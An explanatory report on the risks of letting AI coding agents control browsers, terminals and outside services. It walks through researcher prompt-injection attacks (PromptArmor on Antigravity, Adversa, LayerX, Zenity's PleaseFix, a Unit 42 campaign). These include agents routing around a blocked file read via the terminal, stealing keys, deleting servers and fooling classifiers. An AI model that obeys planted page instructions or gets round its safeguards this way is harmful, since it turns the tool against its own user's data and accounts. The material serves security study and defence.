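# Risks of giving AI coding tools access to browsers and other tools

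## How coding tools gain access to browsers and other tools

An AI coding tool is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to help people write software. Early tools only suggested text, such as the rest of a half-typed line, and changed nothing until the programmer accepted the suggestion. Current tools work as coding agents, which take a task in ordinary language and then edit files, run commands, open web pages and call outside services until the task looks finished. Well-known examples are Codex from OpenAI, Claude Code from Anthropic, GitHub Copilot inside Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Cursor, and Google's Antigravity.

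*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides the history of AI coding tools into three generations: code completion from 2020 to 2022, chat assistants from 2022 to 2024, and agents since then. A bad suggestion from a completion tool did harm only if a person accepted it and ran it, whereas in an agent the software around the model runs what the model writes. The damage a mistake or an attack can do therefore depends on what that software can access, and vendors have greatly expanded that access.

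### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot open a file by itself. To make an agent, developers wrap the model in an ordinary program and give the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs.

In each turn of the loop, the model reads its context, which is all the text and images available to it: the vendor's standing instructions, the user's request, the list of tools, and everything that has happened so far. It then writes a tool call, a short structured request to do something such as read a file or open a web page. The surrounding program carries out the request, perhaps after asking the user, and adds the result to the context. The model reads the longer context and chooses its next step. The loop stops when the model answers without calling a tool.

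Web pages reach the model the same way as output from other tools. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that the model makes a tool call to read a page or open an email, and the content comes back as the tool result.

The file permissions, network connection and logged-in accounts that a coding agent uses belong to the surrounding program and the person who started it, not to the model. If there is a permission prompt, it appears after the model requests a tool call and before the program runs it. Tool results stay in the context, so a sentence the agent reads on a web page at step 3 can still affect what it does at step 30. The model usually runs on the vendor's computers, in which case anything that enters the context also goes to the vendor.

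### From the project folder to a built-in browser

Suppose a small company's login page has stopped working. Customers enter the right password, but the page reloads and shows the login form again. The problem is with the session cookie, a long random string that a website normally gives the browser when someone logs in. The browser stores the cookie and sends it with each later request to that site to show that the visitor has already logged in, so they don't have to enter the password on every page. A recent code change gave the cookie the wrong settings, so browsers reject it. A developer who doesn't know the cause asks a coding agent to fix the page.

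With access to files alone, the agent can read and change anything in the project folder. It can find the login code and correct the odd cookie settings, but it can't check whether the correction works. It can also read any passwords left in configuration files and a good deal of text written by strangers, since most projects contain borrowed code that comes with its own notes and instructions. It can send data directly only to the model's vendor, although code it writes may later run on the company's server.

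An agent that can run commands can start the application, run the tests and install a missing package. But a command normally runs with the same rights as the person who started the tool. Unless a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach) restricts it, the agent can also read the access keys in the developer's home folder, delete files outside the project, publish code, and send data to any machine on the internet with a one-line command. The login task needs almost none of this access. Its tests pass because they check the password without using a real browser, so they don't reveal the fault.

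A built-in browser, which is part of the coding tool and separate from the user's own browser, lets an agent test its changes in the running application. Microsoft's *Use browser tools with agents* describes the cycle for VS Code: the agent changes the code, starts the application, opens it in the browser, clicks and types, checks screenshots and error messages, fixes any problems it finds, and repeats the check. If customers can't log in, for example, the agent can enter a test account, see the login form reappear as customers do, and read a warning about a rejected cookie.

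The same browser also gives the agent access to the rest of the web. The agent may look up the warning on a forum or read a login library's manual, and either can bring text that anybody could have written into its context. It can make changes on sites that accept input from visitors without an account. It can also send data out by typing into a form or by requesting a page, since the site's operator receives any text added to the end of the web address. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a check that Google built against leaks through web addresses, which restricts the addresses that Chrome's AI model composes to known, public ones.

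### Signed-in browser access

The fix now works on the developer's machine but fails on the company's staging site, a private copy of the real site used for testing. The staging site is behind the company's single sign-on, a central login that gives access to many internal services. The tool's built-in browser has no logins, so it can't get past the sign-in screen, but the developer's own browser is already signed in. The developer therefore grants the tool signed-in browser access, which lets it control the user's own browser, including the accounts already logged in there.

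An agent connected to a user's browser can use its session cookies, which work for whoever sends them, so the agent needs no password. Anthropic says that when Claude Code is connected to Chrome, it shares the browser's login state and can open any site the user is signed in to. Google's auto-connect feature similarly attaches an agent to a running copy of Chrome. According to Google's *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect*, the agent then has access to all data in the browser profile, including open tabs, cookies and other data stored by sites.

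The agent needs only one cookie to access the staging site, but the browser profile contains all of the developer's cookies. The agent can therefore read the developer's mail, the customer records, the control panel of the company's cloud provider and perhaps a bank account. It can change anything the developer could change by clicking, and it can send messages in the developer's name. Its requests look like ordinary requests from the developer's own browser. Claude Code can also attach files from the computer to upload fields on web pages, up to 10 MB at a time, so it can send project files directly to websites. Anthropic has it refuse files whose names or folders suggest they contain credentials, such as private keys.

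Browsers have long kept a user's accounts apart through the same-origin policy, which prevents a script on one site from reading another site's data. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port, so two different sites never share one. Without the policy, a page in one tab could use the visitor's cookies to fetch and copy the contents of their mailbox. Chrome adds site isolation, which runs different sites in separate operating-system processes. This makes it harder for a malicious page to reach another site's data, even after it has broken through some of the browser's other checks.

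The browser rule that keeps one site's data away from another applies to scripts, but not to users, who can read a bank balance in one tab and type it into another. An agent operating the browser can move data between sites in the same way. It can read a forum thread and a staging dashboard into one context and act on both sites, and no browser rule keeps their data separate within that context. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, concludes that an attacker who takes over an agent that can interact with arbitrary sites has in effect bypassed site isolation.

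*Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* (2026), an essay comparing nine products, describes a University of Washington test of seven agent-driven browsers. A web page can embed a frame from another site, such as a bank where the visitor is logged in. The page's own scripts cannot read the frame, but in the most exposed products the agent could, because it worked from the page as it appears on the screen, including the frame. Four of the seven browsers met the preconditions for an attack that copies such content out, and the researchers completed the attack against Atlas, a standalone browser that OpenAI offered at the time. Firefox's AI mode, which gives its model a restricted, predefined view of the page, did best but was also the least capable of the seven.

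According to Parker, Google restores the separation between origins by limiting which ones the agent can use for each task. A component that never sees web content decides which origins are relevant and sorts them into those the agent may only read and those on which it may also click and type. Content from any other origin never reaches the model, and what the model has read can flow only to the second group. Google's first version tracked only the read-and-write group. Even the full design reduces leaks but doesn't prevent them all, because many legitimate tasks require reading one site and writing to another, such as copying figures from a dashboard into a supplier's form.

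### Outside services through MCP

An agent can also reach outside services without a browser. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data sources. A small program called an MCP server makes the connection. Maloyan and Namiot list three kinds of thing it can offer: resources (data to read), prompts (reusable instructions), and tools (functions that perform actions). The coding tool puts the names and descriptions of these functions into the model's context, and the model can then call them like any other tool. The server typically holds its own key to the service it connects to.

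For the login page, one server might fetch error reports from a monitoring service, another might read customers' complaints in an issue tracker, and a third might put the repaired page online. Google's tutorial for Antigravity includes a server of the third kind. The user asks in one plain sentence for a new service on Cloud Run, which hosts programs on Google's machines, and the agent configures and deploys it.

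The key determines what the agent can newly read, change and send at this level. A read-only key to an error log adds little, but a broad key adds a lot, and the user has no browser window in which to notice unusual activity. Maloyan and Namiot give the example of the server for GitHub, the site where many companies keep their code. An access token for a set of repositories covers every file in them, so the server does not request approval for each file. Whoever chooses the token can pick a narrower one, whereas a browser by default gives the agent access to every account the user is signed in to.

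The levels overlap in real products. Google's auto-connect feature is an option in an MCP server, and Cursor's *Browser* describes a built-in browser that the agent controls through an MCP server. VS Code's browser tools, by contrast, work without an external server.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows instructions from someone other than its user. Anthropic gives the example of an assistant that drafts replies to a person's emails. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward the other emails to the attacker, and the user may never see it.

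The weakness comes from how language models take in their input. The vendor's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page arrive as one long sequence, and the same network processes all of it. Markers in the sequence can show where a page begins and ends, and companies train their models to give the user's words priority over the page's. That training strongly influences the model's behavior but doesn't guarantee it. Programmers fixed a similar problem in database software, where commands could be hidden in user input, by sending the command and the data separately so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no separate channel for data. Maloyan and Namiot conclude that training a priority order into the model reduces attacks without eliminating them. Parker describes Chrome's planning model as "inherently vulnerable" for as long as it reads untrusted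 pages.

Claude models have become much better at resisting attacks. Anthropic's current test uses attacks from professional red-teamers, who try to break a system so that its makers can fix it. Attacks that reached the model succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against the later Opus 5, before any further safeguards.

Part of the difficulty would remain even with a cleaner separation, because the developer wants the agent to act on things it reads. For example, the agent may need to run commands from a project's setup notes or change a cookie setting based on a forum answer. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists "completing instructions from emails or web content" among the actions that Claude may never take, whatever the user has permitted. Yet an online software manual is web content that consists largely of instructions. A marker around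 the text can't settle whether a sentence is advice or an attack, because that depends on what the user would want.

### Which level makes data theft possible

An attacker can use an agent to steal data when the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails. The researcher Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* applies it to browser agents.

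An agent with file access can usually read the company's private source code and some text written by strangers. If it can also run commands with an open network connection, all three parts of the risk are present as soon as it reads anything an outsider wrote. A sandbox that cuts off the network removes the third part.

For an agent in such a sandbox, the built-in browser completes the condition because it brings in pages written by strangers and gives the agent a way to send data to them. This holds even if the browser contains no logins, because the private data can come from elsewhere. The source code is already in the context, and so is any password the agent came across while looking for the bug. A clean browser profile protects the user's accounts but not the project.

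Access to a signed-in browser meets all three parts of Willison's condition for data theft on its own. A single mailbox is enough, because it holds private messages, receives mail from anybody and can send mail. Theft was usually possible before the tool gained this access, but the access extends the risk from one project to everything the user can open. It also allows harm that Willison's condition doesn't cover, such as a deleted server or a changed bank detail, without any data theft. MCP servers can supply the three parts separately, for example through an issue tracker that the public can write to, a private repository and a tool for posting comments, so each connection may look harmless to the person who adds it.

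Of the three parts, the ability to send data out is the hardest to remove from a browser, because browsers are made to request pages from anywhere. The essay quotes the security company Zenity: "You can't whitelist the entire web." Most products therefore focus on protecting private data and on asking the user first.

### Two designs: Codex in Chrome and Claude's own browser

OpenAI and Anthropic each offer both a built-in browser and an extension for the user's own Chrome. OpenAI's extension starts with all of the user's logins and adds permission prompts, while Anthropic's built-in browser starts with no logins and lets the user bring them in.

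OpenAI released its Chrome extension for Codex in May 2026. It had found that its customers' most common workflows took place in a web browser, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Codex to Google Chrome*. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists the permissions that Chrome may ask the user to accept at installation. They include accessing the page debugger, reading and changing all data on all websites, and reading and changing the browsing history on all signed-in devices. They also cover bookmarks, downloads and communication with other programs on the computer.

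The debugger permission provides most of a coding tool extension's control over web pages, by giving it access to the interface that developers use to inspect and steer them. Anthropic also asks for this permission, and *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains that it allows Claude to click buttons, type text and take screenshots. Anthropic's list does not include the separate permissions for history and bookmarks.

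OpenAI adds its own controls on top of these permissions. Codex prompts the user before interacting with each new website, and the user can allow the site for the current chat, always allow it, or decline. An allowlist and a blocklist store lasting choices. The rules for browsing history are stricter, because Codex needs approval for each request to use it and users can't choose to always allow access. Users can also turn off the website prompts, using a setting that OpenAI labels an elevated risk.

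Chrome enforces the first layer of permissions, and the user grants nearly all of them at installation. The prompts to approve individual websites exist only in OpenAI's software. If that software has a flaw, or the user has turned the prompts off, Chrome's own permissions will not keep the agent out of the user's mailbox. Each approval also applies to a whole host name, so a user who wants the agent to read one document must approve the host that serves all the others.

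Anthropic added a built-in browser to Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that shares a desktop app with Claude Code, in August 2026. According to the company's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, Claude never sees the tabs, bookmarks or passwords in the user's own browser. The user can sign in to sites inside the new browser or import cookies for individual sites from an existing browser. Either way, the logins stay available to Claude in later sessions on that computer. Claude asks before it acts on a site for the first time, the software blocks sites that Anthropic considers high-risk, and a further check compares each action with what the user requested.

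Importing a cookie copies a live session. The password isn't copied, but the site treats the built-in browser as signed in, just like the user's own. How separate the two browsers are therefore depends on which sites the user imports. On August 26, 2026, Anthropic's help article *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* described banking, email and single sign-on sites as unchecked by default. In the November version, every site is selected by default. Banking, email and sign-in providers are labeled and listed first, and the user has to clear the ones that should stay out. A user who accepts the default list gives the tool close to the access it would have in their own signed-in browser, even though the window looks separate. The single sign-on entry matters most, since that one session can open many other services.

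OpenAI's built-in browser has also gained access to signed-in pages. In May 2026 it was a tool for previewing pages, and OpenAI's *In-app browser* said it did not support signed-in pages, cookies or extensions. By July, *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* described sign-in, autofill, password management and extensions, though the browser remained separate from the user's Chrome profile. At the same time, the Codex app became the new ChatGPT desktop app, with Codex as one of its parts, as *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* explains. According to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI set August 9 as the last day for its Atlas browser and moved Atlas's browsing abilities into ChatGPT and Codex.

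ChatGPT keeps the login step separate from the model's activity and checks the login page for signs of phishing, according to MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork*. This protects the password, but the agent can still use the session after login.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can use either a browser pane in its desktop app or the user's own Chrome. The pane was added in July 2026. According to 9to5Mac, it uses a clean profile, and users can choose whether it keeps cookies after the app closes. A project's settings file cannot turn on the Chrome connection, because Anthropic does not want a downloaded repository to be able to connect Claude to the user's browser.

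### VS Code, Cursor and Antigravity

VS Code controls an agent's browser access tab by tab. Copilot's browser tools have been on by default since July 2026, when they became generally available (GitHub, 2026). Pages that the agent opens run in a fresh session without cookies from the user's browsing. The agent cannot access a page that the user opened in VS Code's integrated browser until the user selects "Share with Agent", and the user can withdraw this permission at any time. Sharing a tab also shares its login state. If an agent requests a tab in autopilot mode, when the user may not be watching, VS Code automatically declines. Camera, microphone, location and clipboard-reading access each require the user's explicit approval for a site, and agents cannot give that approval.

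Cursor's built-in browser keeps cookies and stored data between agent sessions but isolates them by workspace, so a login made for one project doesn't carry over to another. By default, the user approves every browser action, but looser settings let chosen actions, or all of them, run without approval.

When a user sends Antigravity to a website, a subordinate agent asks for permission before it tries to open a debugging session with Chrome. Each project has its own settings for which addresses are allowed or blocked and which MCP tools the agent may use. According to Google's *Allowlist / Denylist*, a new site brings up a prompt with an "always allow" button, which adds the site to a local list. A denylist on Google's servers overrides that list, and if the server doesn't respond, the browser blocks the page. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Antigravity Browser Extension* told users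 to install the extension only in a dedicated Chrome profile, separate from their everyday one. Antigravity 2.0 comes with Chrome DevTools for agents, according to Google's *Chrome DevTools for agents*. The software's auto-connect option can attach an agent to the user's own Chrome.

| Product | Logins in its separate browser | Route to existing logins | When it asks, by default | Site lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
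| Codex | User can sign in | Chrome extension | Each new website | User's allowlist and blocklist |
| Claude Cowork | User signs in or imports cookies | Cookie import, or Claude in Chrome | First action on a site | Anthropic blocks high-risk sites |
| Claude Code | Clean profile; keeping cookies is optional | Claude in Chrome | Follows the extension's site permissions | Organisation's lists for the extension |
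| Cursor | Kept per workspace | Sign in again inside Cursor | Each browser action | Allowlist for enterprises |
| VS Code with Copilot | None in pages the agent opens | User shares a tab of the integrated browser | Before access to a user's tab | Administrator's allowed and denied domains |
| Antigravity | Special Chrome profile (2025 extension) | Auto-connect to the user's Chrome | Start of a Chrome session; each new site | User's allowlist, Google's denylist |

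All of these browsers run on the user's computer. Other agents use a browser in the vendor's cloud. *Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* points out that Devin, another coding agent, can save the signed-in state of a cloud browser so that every new session of the whole team inherits it. An attacker who gets into that shared profile may get the whole team's logged-in sessions, whereas hijacking a local agent gives access only to those on one machine. Google's Jules, which works through coding tasks in the background, has no browser and reaches outside systems only through an approved list of interfaces.

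An enterprise can use a site list to limit the agent to approved origins, but Cursor cautions that the limit applies only to addresses the agent opens directly. The browser will still load an unlisted site if the agent clicks a link to it on an approved page, or if a redirect or script on that page leads there. Cursor then blocks the agent from clicking or typing on the unlisted site, but the browser has already sent the request, including any data in the URL.

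## How a web page can turn the agent against its user

In November 2025, about a week after Google released Antigravity, the security company PromptArmor showed that a single web page could make the tool give away a developer's passwords. *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a developer who wants to connect an application to a new payments feature in Oracle's business software, finds a how-to guide on a blog, and gives the agent the link. By the end of the session, an attacker has the developer's access keys for Amazon's cloud and pieces of private source code. PromptArmor played both attacker and victim, so nobody lost real data.

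Antigravity had a safeguard at almost every step of this attack, and none of them stopped it.

### From hidden text to stolen keys

The attacker's instructions were halfway down the guide in one-point type, too small for a person to notice, but the model could read them as easily as the rest of the page. Software that prepares a web page for a model often extracts the text and discards the styling, so the text's size and color no longer matter. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested this with a fake council page about bin collections that contained six instructions for AI assistants. The extraction step dropped two, one in a code comment and one in an image's description, but the other four reached the model as ordinary text. One of those four was a visible note. The other three were invisible to a human visitor because they were in white letters on a white background, a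 block that browsers never display, and an element one pixel in size.

The only safeguard at this stage was the developer's own check of the guide, which would miss hidden text. Giving the model screenshots instead of extracted text wouldn't fully solve the problem, because attackers can also put instructions in images.

The hidden text told the agent to collect code and credentials and submit them to an online tool that would supposedly help explain the Oracle integration. No such tool existed. The model's training to put the user's instructions above a page's should have helped here, but the page presented the theft as one more step in the task, without openly contradicting the user. The reasoning Google's Gemini model wrote before acting shows that it treated the tool as one it had to call.

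The keys were in a file named .env, where many projects keep their passwords. Developers usually list this file in .gitignore, which tells the version-control program Git to leave it out of the shared code. By default, Antigravity stops the agent from reading anything on that list. When Antigravity refused to let the agent open the file, the agent printed the contents with a standard terminal command. PromptArmor says Gemini came up with this workaround on its own. The restriction covered the agent's file-reading tool but not the terminal, which runs with the developer's permissions. If the operating system had blocked the agent and its terminal commands from reading the file, as a sandbox can, both attempts would have failed.

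Antigravity could have prompted the developer for approval before running that command. But during setup it recommends settings that let the model decide when a command or plan needs human review, and PromptArmor accepted them by clicking "next". As a result, a model that the attacker had already misled decided whether the command needed review.

Once the keys were in its context, the agent ran a short script that converted the keys and code into characters a web address can contain, and added them to the end of an address the attacker was monitoring. It then told Antigravity's browser agent to open that address, and the browser's request sent the data to the attacker.

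Antigravity limits its browser with an allowlist, but the default list included webhook.site, a public service that programmers use to test the messages their software sends. Anyone can create an address there and see every request that reaches it. An allowlist protects data only if the approved sites are safe places to send it. Approving a request-logging site means trusting all of its users, because data sent to an address goes to whoever created it.

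A developer watching the agent could still have stopped it. But one of Antigravity's main features is a screen for running several agents at once, so most of them will usually run unattended. Antigravity warns new users about data theft, but PromptArmor called it "extremely implausible" that users would review every action and keep sensitive data away from the agent.

Turning off the browser tools would have stopped this version of the attack, but PromptArmor says it found three other ways to get data out without them. In the same week, the researcher Johann Rehberger described two such routes in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*. One used Antigravity's tool for fetching web addresses, which ran without asking the user. The other used images. If the agent's answer includes an image whose address has private data attached, Antigravity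 sends out that data when it fetches the image.

PromptArmor doesn't give a version number or say how many attempts it made. Its demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often.

### What Google has changed since

Some of these weaknesses were older than Antigravity. Google built the product on code from Windsurf, an earlier coding tool, which it licensed for about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported the leaks to Windsurf in May 2025, and they were still there when Google released Antigravity. After researchers began reporting problems, Google published a list of known issues and said it was working on fixes. Willison (2025) noted that the list included both data theft and the running of an attacker's code through the browser agent, which made new reports of these issues ineligible for rewards.

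The allowlist problem may have lasted for months. Agentpedia's *antigravity security guide* said in March 2026 that webhook.site was still on the default list. It cited a test by the company FireTail in which invisible characters in code comments made Antigravity send whole source files to webhook.site. Agentpedia is a third party, so its claim about the list is weaker evidence than a statement from Google would be.

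Antigravity also has a stricter setting called Secure Mode. In April 2026, CyberScoop reported that Pillar Security, another security company, had found that one of the agent's built-in tools ran before Secure Mode checked anything, so an attacker could run code even with the setting on. As with the flaw that exposed the .env file, the protection covered some of the agent's tools but missed another that could do the same damage.

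Google released Antigravity 2.1.1 on June 22, 2026. According to a reply to Erick_Joseph in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, this version included security fixes for the agent. With strict mode on, the agent now asks before it opens sensitive folders such as .vscode and .cache. Antigravity's site prompts and denylist help against unfamiliar addresses, but a request to a logging site already on the allowlist will go through unless that site is also on the denylist.

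Willison advises that any keys a coding agent can see should belong to accounts that are separate from the live product and have strict spending limits, so that a thief can't do much with them. This advice works whether or not Google has fixed everything.

### How much depends on the model

In October 2026, the security company Adversa AI tested GitHub Copilot CLI, the terminal version of Copilot, by having it read one web page in autopilot mode, in which it carries out steps without stopping to ask. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the contents of a file of production passwords and keys reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later. Nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine. The test also showed that the outcome can depend heavily on the model.

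Adversa had encrypted the instructions on the page. The page also supplied the means of decrypting them, and the agent did so. A filter that checks only incoming pages for suspicious wording misses such instructions, because they become readable only after the page has passed the check. Adversa had already used this technique against the chatbots Grok and Gemini. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* explains that the model decrypts the text in its own code-running environment and then trusts the result as its own.

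One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, while two others refused. When model selection is left on Auto, Copilot picks the model, and Adversa says the user "does not choose, and does not see" which one. The risk from the same page with the same settings could therefore be close to zero or about one in two, depending on the model. Heaton doesn't say how many attempts were made or which version of Copilot CLI Adversa used, so the 50% figure is only a rough guide. Even a much lower rate could be enough for an attacker, who can leave a page online and wait for many agents to read it.

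Choosing a recent model doesn't remove the risk either. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which Rehberger asked Claude Code, running Opus 5 with automatic approval, to summarize a web page. Claude Code ran an attacker's code in up to 80% of attempts.

Outside autopilot mode, Copilot CLI asks for approval before running risky commands, but it runs a list of supposedly read-only commands without asking. In February 2026, PromptArmor found that one of these commands could start other programs. After the agent read instructions planted in a borrowed project's notes, PromptArmor's attack used that command to download and run malware without approval. GitHub doesn't regard Adversa's attack as a vulnerability, on the grounds that the user chose to point the agent at untrusted content.

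### Reaching signed-in accounts

The Antigravity and Copilot attacks stole files from the developer's machine. If the agent controls a browser where the user is logged in, a web page can also reach the user's online accounts. LayerX, a browser security company, demonstrated this in June 2026 with an attack it calls BioShocking, after a video game whose main character follows orders because he has a false picture of reality.

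In LayerX's test, the user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. To continue, the agent has to give wrong answers, such as that 2 + 2 is 5. The last step sends the agent to what looks like another page of the puzzle, where it must copy some text. That address redirects to the user's work repository on GitHub, where the user is already logged in. The agent copies the login details for a server and hands them over to finish the puzzle. The attack worked on all six products LayerX tested: the browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, and Anthropic's Chrome extension, which Claude Code can also use.

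This attack doesn't need tiny or invisible text. LayerX argues that once an agent has accepted the rules of a game, it stops treating its actions as real and no longer applies its safety training. That may be right, but LayerX doesn't report testing the last step without the puzzle, and some of the agents might have copied the credentials anyway.

The test has other limits. LayerX used a plain text file in a controlled environment and did not report version numbers or how many attempts it made. The user also had to ask the agent to play a stranger's game, which few developers would do in a browser they use for work.

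LayerX reported the problem to the six companies between October 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI fixed it in Atlas. LayerX lists Anthropic's patch as failed and says that Perplexity, which makes Comet, closed or ignored the report. The other three companies didn't respond. LayerX recommends that agents ask the user before they read anything from a signed-in account. In this case, the user would probably have found it strange to be asked about copying data from GitHub in the middle of a puzzle.

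### Attacks through ordinary email and comments

The security company Zenity showed, with a family of attacks it calls PleaseFix, that the user doesn't have to do anything as unusual as playing a stranger's game. SiliconANGLE's *Zenity warns of inherent security risks in agentic browsers* (2026) described the first report, which concerned Comet, in March. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Zenity extended the attacks to Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*.

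Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an attack in which the victim asks Claude to summarize some recent emails. One of them looks like a friendly invitation to coffee, but it also contains hidden text, instructions inside an image, and passages formatted to look like turns in Claude's conversation with its user. Because the model reads the email and the conversation as one sequence, it can mistake these passages for real messages from the user.

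The email led Claude to run the attacker's code in the browser. Claude refuses code that looks harmful, so the researchers put the harmful part in a software package on their own server and had Claude load it for a seemingly routine purpose. Claude judged the request without seeing what the package would do.

The code ran inside the victim's signed-in browser, so its requests carried the victim's cookies. It copied the inbox and gave the attacker's account access to every file in the victim's Google Drive, which would survive a password change. Zenity then used the mailbox to take over other accounts. Many services email a code or a link when someone logs in or forgets a password, so the researchers requested these for the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts and read them in the inbox. Claude still delivered the summary, and the victim had no obvious reason to suspect anything was wrong.

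Claude's extension has an "ask before acting" mode, in which Claude proposes a plan and the user approves the sites it will use. Zenity says the attack worked in that mode too, because the tool that runs code in a page didn't require approval for the site. In the Drive theft, the planted text made Claude add Google Drive to its plan, and the user approved the plan because it looked reasonable. Zenity and the press call these attacks "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sent, although the Drive theft did require one approval.

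Zenity reported its findings to Anthropic in December 2025 and January 2026, and Anthropic treated them as information rather than as a vulnerability to fix. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* described both the Claude and Atlas attacks as still unpatched when Zenity published the details. Zenity says the risks in Claude in Chrome persist, but its report doesn't name the model tested or give a success rate. Newer Claude models resist prompt injection much better, so the same email may now fail more often.

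The Atlas attack begins with a comment under a popular post on X. When a user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment sends the agent to the attacker's site, where the sign-up appears to require a few extra tasks. In completing them, Atlas sends a phishing message from the user's WhatsApp account to every contact. Zenity uses the term "intent collision" for the general method, in which the agent merges the attacker's goal and the user's request into a single plan and carries out both.

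Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* calls Atlas the most hardened of the agentic browsers it had tested, and explains how the researchers got past four of its defenses:

- A classifier, a program that sorts content into safe and unsafe, looked for malicious pages. It judged one screenful at a time, so it missed instructions spread thinly over a long page.
- Another classifier looked for prompt injection but was much weaker in Hebrew than in English.
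- A check on sensitive sites stopped Atlas from navigating to WhatsApp, but it was judging whether the user wanted this, and a more convincing story satisfied it.
- Atlas's standing instructions told it to ask before sending a message. The attacker's text claimed that the user had already agreed.

All four depended on judging whether something looked wrong, and the attacker could keep rewriting the page until it passed. Success also varied. Before the researchers worked out how the page classifier operated, they noticed that Atlas was more likely to continue on a small laptop screen than on a large one.

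In a second attack, Atlas filled a shopping cart on Amazon and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but it would not press the final purchase button. After spending a couple of days on this, Zenity concluded that the limit was fixed in Atlas's code. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. The limit on pressing the button didn't prevent a purchase by other means, much as Antigravity's file restriction hadn't prevented the agent from reading the file through the terminal.

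OpenAI acknowledged the risk in February 2026, but there was no patch. Zenity says no simple patch was possible, because such a browser is meant to read pages and act on them. OpenAI has since retired Atlas, and Zenity's results don't show how well Atlas's successors, ChatGPT and Codex, would resist the same attacks.

Some of the other PleaseFix attacks matter especially to programmers. Notebookcheck reports that several of the browsers could reach localhost, the address a computer uses for programs running on itself. Developers often use it to test their work, and database consoles and other powerful tools often trust any request from there. Through localhost, Comet gave the researchers remote control of the computer. Edge corrupted a database, and Gemini deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account. After reading a calendar invitation, Comet also let an attacker take over a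 password manager. Perplexity then blocked Comet's access to local files, but Zenity got around the fix twice. Some of the companies Zenity contacted issued patches, and others said the behavior was intended.

### Evidence of real attacks

In all of these demonstrations, researchers attacked accounts and machines they controlled. There is much less evidence of criminals using web pages against coding agents. Criminals do target developers who use these tools, but in the case Heaton describes, they used a worm that spread through software packages, not through web pages that an agent read. The worm infected more than 400 packages in npm, the public library of JavaScript code, and could run again whenever a developer started an AI coding session.

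A lack of known victims isn't strong evidence that web-page attacks don't happen. Adversa's test left no sign on the screen, and Claude gave Zenity's victim the requested summary. A company might not discover a stolen key until somebody used it, and by then it could be hard to trace the theft to a page an agent had read weeks earlier.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on December 5, 2026, that 531 web domains served the same file of instructions for coding agents, according to Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file*. The file was at an address where agents often look for a plain-text version of a web page. It described a backup service and contained instructions to copy the project's entire Git history there at the start and end of each session and at several points in between. A project's history can contain passwords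 that somebody deleted from the current version years ago.

Unlike the text in PromptArmor's guide, these instructions were visible, so a filter that looks for hidden text would not catch them. They read like normal advice about programming tools and even included sensible warnings, such as never to commit secrets. To resist them, an agent would have to recognize that a page it happened to read should not determine where the user's code goes.

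Unit 42 thinks a single hosting operator or a shared tool probably added the file to all the sites, since 521 of the 523 with a recorded server address were in two neighboring address ranges belonging to one hosting provider. Most of the sites were parked, newly registered or gambling sites, although 20 were among the million most popular on the web. Somebody registered the backup service's domain on November 1, about a month before Unit 42 saw the file. Unit 42 had not connected to the service and didn't know how long the file had been online or whether any agent had followed the instructions.

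## Security flaws in built-in browsers and extensions

In the attacks described so far, the model acted on text in a web page or an email. A coding tool can also be insecure because its built-in browser lets web pages do things that an ordinary browser forbids. Such flaws would remain even if the model resisted every prompt injection.

On October 29, 2026, the security company Forever Security published five such flaws, one each in Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, the app that contains Claude Code and Claude Cowork. It calls the pattern EMBRACE, short for an embedded browser trusted like a real one. Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, notes that Forever sells software for monitoring AI agents on company computers, so the report is also advertising. But the vendors' responses also support the findings. GitHub fixed one of the flaws before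 Forever reported it, Cursor fixed another, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each acknowledged the problem in their own product.

### What an ordinary browser forbids

Nearly every web page contains scripts, small programs that run on the visitor's computer, and the visitor rarely knows who wrote them. Browser makers therefore treat every page as hostile. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) describes three rules that follow from this: a page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser decides what the address bar shows.

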